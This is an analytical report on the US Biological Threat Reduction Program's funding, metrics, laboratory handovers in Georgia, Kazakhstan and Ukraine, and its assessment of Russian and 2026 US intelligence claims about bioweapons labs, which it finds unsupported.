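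The last complaint was about money. The council calculated that American organisations received almost 75 per cent of the joint research budget from 1998 to 2007, though its itemised costs work out to 70 per cent ($46.6 million of $66.1 million). Contractors' management and fees came to $11.5 million, more than the $9 million in grants that reached the partner institutes. An American scientific adviser to BTRP replied that the institutes had started with poor buildings and no modern safety programmes, and that the American share would fall once the institutes reached US standards. There appears to be no later breakdown showing whether it did.

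### How BTRP scores its own work

Congress requires CTR to measure its results, and CTR's 2013 scorecard did so by counting. Counting suited missiles and submarines, since destroying a missile plainly reduces the threat. For biology, the scorecard counted the laboratories that BTRP had built and equipped, which does not measure whether anyone in them can diagnose anthrax. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published one set of scorecard figures, which lists 47 laboratories secured out of a target of 82.

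In 2012, the National Academy of Sciences advised BTRP to measure what a country could do that it could not do before. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, then proposed 73 measures. Kharaishvili and colleagues describe the resulting framework, which has 24 measures supported by 170 indicators, with separate scores from 1 to 5 for human and animal health. BTRP tried it in two countries in 2014, revised it after assessments in 21 countries, and has reviewed scores every year since 2017. Each measure gets four scores: the country's starting level, its current level, the level BTRP expects it to reach with the available money, and the level it could reach in five years without financial or political limits.

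For laboratory diagnosis, a country scores 2 if selected laboratories can do traditional tests well. It scores 3 if samples also move through a national referral system and get modern tests, as the farmer's sample did. It scores 4 if it can sustain this.

This is a clear improvement on counting buildings, but BTRP rejected one of the more informative measures. It would have recorded the number of suspected outbreaks of priority diseases over 12 months and the percentage that officials investigated. BTRP thought the data would be hard to collect and the measure might penalise countries with few outbreaks. These objections are reasonable, but without the measure a country can earn the same credit for an exercise as for handling a real outbreak.

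BTRP does not publish the scores either, so outsiders cannot check Kharaishvili and colleagues' claim that most partner countries are making the expected progress. Two of the four authors worked for the contractors Jacobs and Booz Allen Hamilton, one for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and one for the US Environmental Protection Agency.

### Two studies of research and training

The 2021 study by Yeh and colleagues covered the American, British and German research programmes in Kazakhstan. By then BTRP had spent more than $25 million there on some 30 projects, and Germany had spent €2.5 million on three. Yeh's team sent 21 questions to 37 people who had taken part in at least one of the projects, and 11 replied.

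Most of the 11 respondents said that their institute had no standard way of finding and ranking funding opportunities, and they disagreed about whether it had an overall funding strategy. Their publication counts ranged from 2 to 18. With so few respondents, no comparison group and no earlier survey, the study can't show that the programmes caused any change. The survey team noticed more Kazakh scientists as first or senior authors on joint papers, which is a better sign than the number of papers because it suggests who is directing the work. The survey received no funding, but several authors worked at institutes that had taken part in the projects, including the German military's microbiology institute.

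The evidence from Azerbaijan is descriptive, not experimental. From 2011, scientists submitted 32 research ideas to BTRP. Eleven became short proposals, seven of those won funding, and two of the funded projects were complete by the time Aliyeva and colleagues wrote. Six workshops on grant and scientific writing between 2012 and 2015 drew 193 attendees, counting some people more than once. Many of the rejected ideas concerned diseases outside BTRP's list, so the rejections reflect its priorities as much as the scientists' ability.

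The most encouraging result was that Azerbaijani scientists won funding for all four proposals they sent to their own country's science foundation. This is some evidence that the training produced skills people could use without BTRP, although nobody knows how the same scientists would have done without the training. The paper's four authors worked for Bechtel and two other organisations that helped to deliver the programme, yet they declared that they had no commercial or financial relationships that might pose a conflict of interest.

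### Evidence from real outbreaks

Papers, trained staff and new buildings are outputs, which do not by themselves show that the threat has shrunk. A smaller threat would mean fewer chances to steal a pathogen and faster detection of outbreaks. Detection speed is the easier of the two to measure. In 2007 the National Research Council asked for an early evaluation of whether Georgia's network gave better information than traditional methods, and whether that information improved people's health. There appears to be no published comparison of detection times before and after BTRP's work in any of the six countries.

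COVID-19 was a test of the laboratories, because the machines that detect anthrax genes can also detect a new virus. The Department of Defense states that its help "directly and measurably" improved Ukraine's response to outbreaks, including COVID-19, but it gives no measurement. The number of coronavirus tests that the 46 sites ran, and how quickly they returned results compared with other Ukrainian laboratories, would help to show whether the claim is true. The department also credits the programme with helping Ukraine to control African swine fever, again without figures. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Biological Threat Reduction Program* (2023) goes further, claiming that early detection has helped partners contain outbreaks at their source, but it does not name any of these outbreaks.

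Georgia offers the strongest evidence that a country has put EIDSS to use. Kasradze and colleagues used its records from 2008 to 2013 to study national anthrax trends. CAREC (2023), the Central Asia Regional Economic Cooperation programme, found the system still working for both human and animal disease, with local laboratories using it for analysis and routine reporting, so officials had kept it in use for about 15 years. The EIDSS records link each urgent notification to its laboratory result, so Georgia's health ministry probably has the data to work out whether suspected anthrax cases are now confirmed faster.

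## Handing over the laboratories and testing the weapons claims

When a laboratory is ready, BTRP has to hand it over to a government that can run it and pay for it. The dates when governments took over ownership and costs also help in judging the weapons claims, because most of those claims start from the fact that the Pentagon provided funding.

### How a handover works

Engineers first commission the building by testing that the airflow, alarms, sterilisers and back-up power work as designed. Staff then train until they can run the rooms without the contractor, and national regulators license the laboratory to handle dangerous pathogens. A ministry takes legal title to the building and equipment. The United States reduces its payments in stages while the host government takes over the cost of salaries, electricity, repairs and supplies.

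The budget is the part of a handover most likely to go wrong. By the National Research Council's 2007 estimates, a host government will spend as much on running a central laboratory within 12 years as the laboratory cost to build.

If salaries are too low, the people BTRP trained will leave. If nobody pays for maintenance, level 3 rooms eventually fail their airflow checks, and staff must stop work or continue unsafely. If test chemicals run out, live cultures build up again at the sites BTRP had tried to clear. None of this changes the legal status of the handover, so a signed transfer document is poor evidence that a laboratory still works. The date of its last containment check and the number of tests it runs each month would be better evidence.

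### The Lugar Center

The Richard Lugar Center for Public Health Research in Tbilisi is Georgia's central reference laboratory. It belongs to the National Center for Disease Control and Public Health, which answers to the health ministry. But the original agreement was between the Pentagon and Georgia's defence ministry, and this later made the laboratory an easy target for suspicion.

The cost is uncertain. The 2007 estimate was $60 million. A figure of about $350 million also circulates, but it covers the whole US programme in Georgia up to 2018 and has no firm public source.

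Accounts of the handover give different dates, mainly because they refer to different events:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2011 | The building opened |
| August 2013 | It became fully operational |
| 2015 | The United States completed the transfer of the laboratory network to Georgia |
| 2018 | Georgia began paying the full running costs |

The 2015 date comes from a US embassy statement of September 2026, which Geotimes reproduced in *აშშ-ის ელჩის მოვალეობის შემსრულებელი ემი დიაზი ლუგარის ცენტრს ეწვია* (2026). The embassy described the centre as part of a network of 20 laboratories that the United States had "fully" transferred to the Georgian government, but did not define "fully". If the embassy meant ownership, the date is compatible with Georgia taking over the last of the costs three years later.

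American scientists stayed after the handover. In August 2026, the acting US ambassador, Amy Diaz, visited and met staff from the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, a US Army medical laboratory, and from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to the embassy, their monitoring of infectious diseases helps inform the US government and its partners, including Georgia's defence forces. The army therefore has an interest in the work, but tracking diseases that might infect soldiers is a normal task for military medicine.

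### Kazakhstan and Ukraine

Kazakhstan's central laboratory in Almaty is closest to the Georgian model, and it was validated four years after the Lugar Center became fully operational. The date when Kazakhstan took over the running costs is less clear. If the ratio of running costs to construction costs is the same as in the 2007 estimates, the laboratory, which cost $102 million to build, would cost about $8.5 million a year to run.

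In Ukraine, BTRP mostly improved laboratories that the health and agriculture ministries already owned, so there was less to transfer. ODNI's *BIOLAB Slides* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, give the cost of four of them:

| Laboratory | US spending (millions of dollars) | Permit for dangerous pathogens |
|---|---|---|
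| Central reference laboratory, Odesa anti-plague institute | 3.49 | September 2010 |
| Institute of Veterinary Medicine | 2.11 | "In progress" |
| Zakarpattia diagnostic laboratory | 1.92 | March 2012 |
| Kherson diagnostic laboratory | 1.73 | "In progress" |

All four together cost $9.3 million, less than a tenth of the price of the Almaty building. A smaller laboratory is easier for a ministry to maintain, although a dozen small ones need a dozen sets of trained staff. Missing permits, like the two here, can also stall a handover, because a finished laboratory cannot legally handle the pathogens it was built for until the regulator approves it. The permit information came from an undated embassy web page, so the approvals may have come later.

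### Russia's claims about the Lugar Center

Arguments about these laboratories often mix up four questions: whether the United States paid for them, whether they held dangerous pathogens, whether oversight and security were good enough, and whether anyone made weapons. People often present the funding and the pathogens as proof of weapons work.

Russian officials were accusing the Lugar Center of weapons work by 2017. They made their most detailed accusation in October 2018, after Igor Giorgadze, a former Georgian security minister living in Russia, published papers that he linked to the laboratory. Russia's defence ministry cited the papers as evidence that 73 people had died in drug trials there, and suggested that the trials were a cover for testing a lethal agent.

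Georgian officials replied that the records came from the national programme to eliminate hepatitis C, whose patients included people with advanced liver disease. Some deaths are expected in such a group. The US State Department called the allegations "groundless".

Georgia then invited a team of international experts to inspect the centre in November 2018. One of them, the biological weapons researcher Filippa Lentzos, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the team had access to the whole site, examined documents and interviewed staff. They found nothing unusual for a legitimate laboratory of its kind.

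A visit by invitation can't rule out earlier wrongdoing, and the hosts had time to prepare. But the experts had at least examined the building, whereas Russia's case depended on medical records that had a more ordinary explanation. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so a voluntary visit like this is about the strongest check available.

### Russia's claims about Ukraine in 2022

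On 6 March 2022, ten days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a Russian spokesperson claimed that the operation had revealed an "emergency cleanup" of a Pentagon-funded military biological programme. Reason's *Tulsi Gabbard's not-so-shocking revelation of U.S.-funded veterinary biolabs in Ukraine* (2026) recounts how a Chinese spokesman and several American commentators took up the claim. The destruction of strains is weak evidence for the claim, because the World Health Organization recommended destroying them for safety reasons, and a laboratory that did no weapons work might well have done so too.

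Russia took the matter to the UN Security Council on 11 March and again a week later, when it circulated documents that it said supported its case. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, replied that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine, according to Global Issues' *No sign of Ukraine bioweapons labs says disarmament chief* (2022). UN News' *UN still sees no sign of biological weapons in Ukraine* (2022) reports that her deputy repeated this in October. Russia had failed to persuade the UN, but the UN's statements were not the result of an investigation. It had not inspected the laboratories and had no mandate to do so.

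The Convention gives a member with a complaint two options. Under Article V, it can request consultations among the members. Russia did this, and the members met in Geneva in August and September 2022. Ukraine's foreign ministry, as quoted in Ukrinform's *FM comments on latest claims about “US-funded biolaboratories” in Ukraine*, describes the outcome as "no confirmation whatsoever" of the allegations. The meeting did not confirm them, but it ended without consensus, so it did not formally clear Ukraine either.

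Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention allows a complaint to the Security Council, which can order an investigation. Russia filed one in October 2022. Its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, relied partly on the 2005 agreement between the Pentagon and Ukraine's health ministry that began BTRP's work there. The agreement proves that the US military funded the work, but its stated purpose was to stop pathogens and expertise from being used for weapons.

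Nobody had used Article VI in this way before, and UN News quotes a UN official explaining that the Convention's members had never agreed how such an investigation should work. Russia proposed a commission of all 15 Council members. Albania's delegate objected that Russia's documents contained no tangible evidence, according to a UN summary of one debate. On 2 November, only Russia and China voted for the commission. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. Improve the News' *UN Security Council Rejects Moscow's Call for Bio Weapons Probe* also records the rejection. The proposal was seven votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even without a veto.

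### The US intelligence release of 2026

In May 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced a review of more than 120 US-funded laboratories in over 30 countries. bne IntelliNews' *Gabbard’s overseas biolab probe revives debate over US-funded research in Ukraine* (2026) reports that more than 40 were in Ukraine and that officials linked many of the 120-plus laboratories to CTR.

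Gabbard's office published its evidence on 12 June. The accompanying press release, ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026), accuses "powerful people" of covering up the laboratories. It also claims that some of them did gain-of-function research (experiments that give a microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily), but does not claim that any of them made weapons.

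The evidence consisted of four slides. They carry the page numbers 10, 2, 3 and 5, so they probably came from a longer presentation.

- **A veterinary institute in Kharkiv.** This slide is an intelligence assessment. Fox News' *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified data on US-funded foreign biolabs* reports that the institute held hundreds of samples of dangerous pathogens, including *Brucella*. The analysts warned that Russia might damage or capture the institute, or use it in propaganda.
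- **"Over 40 Labs Built and Supported".** A map of Ukraine accompanies a list of microbes that includes anthrax, plague, SARS and Ebola. The slide calls strains left over from the Soviet period "BW pathogens", using the abbreviation for biological weapons.
- **Construction costs.** This is the source of the figures for the four Ukrainian laboratories above.
- **"Web of Connections to U.S. BW Defense Industry".** A diagram links Ukrainian laboratories to contractors, universities and government bodies. A note adds that the United States paid a Ukrainian scientist to study the genomes of bird flu and other highly infectious viruses.

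The Express Tribune's *Intel chief Tulsi Gabbard claims US ran 120 biolabs across 30 countries* (2026) pointed out that the release identified only four laboratories. The Kharkiv institute brings the total to five of the claimed 120. None of the slides describes a gain-of-function experiment. Studying a virus's genome can mean just sequencing it, which is how laboratories identify a new strain.

The charge of a cover-up is also weak. According to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, the Kharkiv slide itself states that the Pentagon's funding was already public. Kyiv Independent's *Tulsi Gabbard's last pass to Russia* notes that the State Department described BTRP's work in Ukraine online in April 2020, although that page has since disappeared.

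A fairer complaint concerns how the Biden administration replied to Russia in March 2022. It denied that the United States owned or operated biological laboratories in Ukraine. At about the same time, Victoria Nuland, a senior State Department official, told Congress that Ukraine had "biological research facilities" and that Russian forces might try to seize them. Both statements can be true, because Ukraine owned the laboratories and the United States helped pay for them. But someone who heard only the denial could easily have concluded that the United States was not involved.

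### The replies to Gabbard

Pandora Report (2026), the newsletter of George Mason University's biodefence programme, objected that none of the material came from a finished intelligence report and that nothing in it supported Gabbard's allegations. It called the map "grossly inaccurate". *Ukraine's Health Ministry comments on US intelligence chief's claims about "US biolabs" in Ukraine* (Kutielieva and Tyshchenko, 2026) gives examples of the map's errors: it puts Kyiv in the wrong place, marks a site called "Cherniv", and treats the region of Zakarpattia as a city.

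The newsletter also stated, citing the conservative activist Laura Loomer, that the last two slides came directly from a Russian briefing. DisinfoWatch, a Canadian group that tracks foreign propaganda, wrote only that the fourth slide "may" reuse a graphic that Russia submitted to the Security Council in 2022. Gabbard's office declined to tell NOTUS where the documents came from. Confirmation of a Russian origin would be embarrassing for an intelligence agency, but it would not make the construction costs false. The third slide cites the embassy's website for its permits, and the costs may well have come from there too.

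Ukraine's foreign ministry rejected the accusations and pointed to the consultations of 2022. The health ministry correctly added that laboratories around the world keep pathogen samples for diagnosis and research. It also claimed that its laboratories were not "capable" of being used to develop biological weapons. This went too far, since even the National Research Council had accepted that misuse was possible, and a better defence is that there is no sign of any misuse.

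Russia quickly used the release. Maria Zakharova, the foreign ministry's spokesperson, endorsed it. A monitoring group told the Kyiv Independent that a pro-Russian bot network put out at least six fake videos about it in one day. On 19 June Lieutenant General Alexei Rtishchev, who heads Russia's chemical and biological defence troops, cited the map and its list of pathogens. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that the defence ministry called the documents further evidence that Ukraine had broken the Convention.

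By October, Gabbard had left office and Russia was citing her at the UN. A Russian diplomat told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that Ukrainian laboratories had developed parts of biological weapons, or were still doing so, and cited Gabbard in support, according to Sputnik's *俄外交部：在五角大楼的支持下 在乌克兰本地研发过生物武器组件* (2026). She had made claims about funding and risky research, not about weapons.

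### Money, pathogens, security and weapons

There is no real dispute about the money, since the Pentagon has published its own total for Ukraine.

Some of the laboratories certainly held dangerous pathogens, which BTRP was there to secure, but it is much less certain which laboratories held which ones. The second slide gives one list for the whole country, with no quantities or locations. The entries for Ebola and Marburg are especially doubtful, because live work with those viruses normally requires biosafety level 4, one level above anything BTRP is known to have built in the region. The list might include microbes that staff only learned to recognise or test for.

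The critics' strongest arguments concern oversight and wartime security. The United States has the right to check how Ukraine uses its aid, but critics quoted by bne IntelliNews argue that the money passes through so many agencies, contractors and sub-grantees that even members of Congress struggle to follow it. Gabbard's office said in June that it was still trying to find out where the laboratories were and what they contained. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency may well have better records, but it has published no inventory.

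The war also poses a real danger. Russian forces occupied Kherson, where one of the four laboratories in the cost table is located, for more than eight months in 2022. One delegate told the Security Council that Ukraine had repeatedly asked Russia what had happened to biological materials in occupied areas and had received no answer. In March 2022, Gabbard called for a ceasefire around the laboratories until they were secured and the pathogens destroyed, an appeal that partly matched the World Health Organization's advice.

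Russia has produced no credible public evidence of a weapons programme. The Convention allows countries to keep dangerous microbes for medical and defensive work, so a vial of anthrax in a diagnostic laboratory is weak evidence. Signs of a weapons programme would include stocks far larger than diagnosis requires, equipment for drying microbes into a fine powder, or tests of sprayers and munitions. Russia has held Ukrainian territory containing public health laboratories since 2022, so it has had a better opportunity than any other accuser to show such evidence to outside inspectors, but it has not done so.
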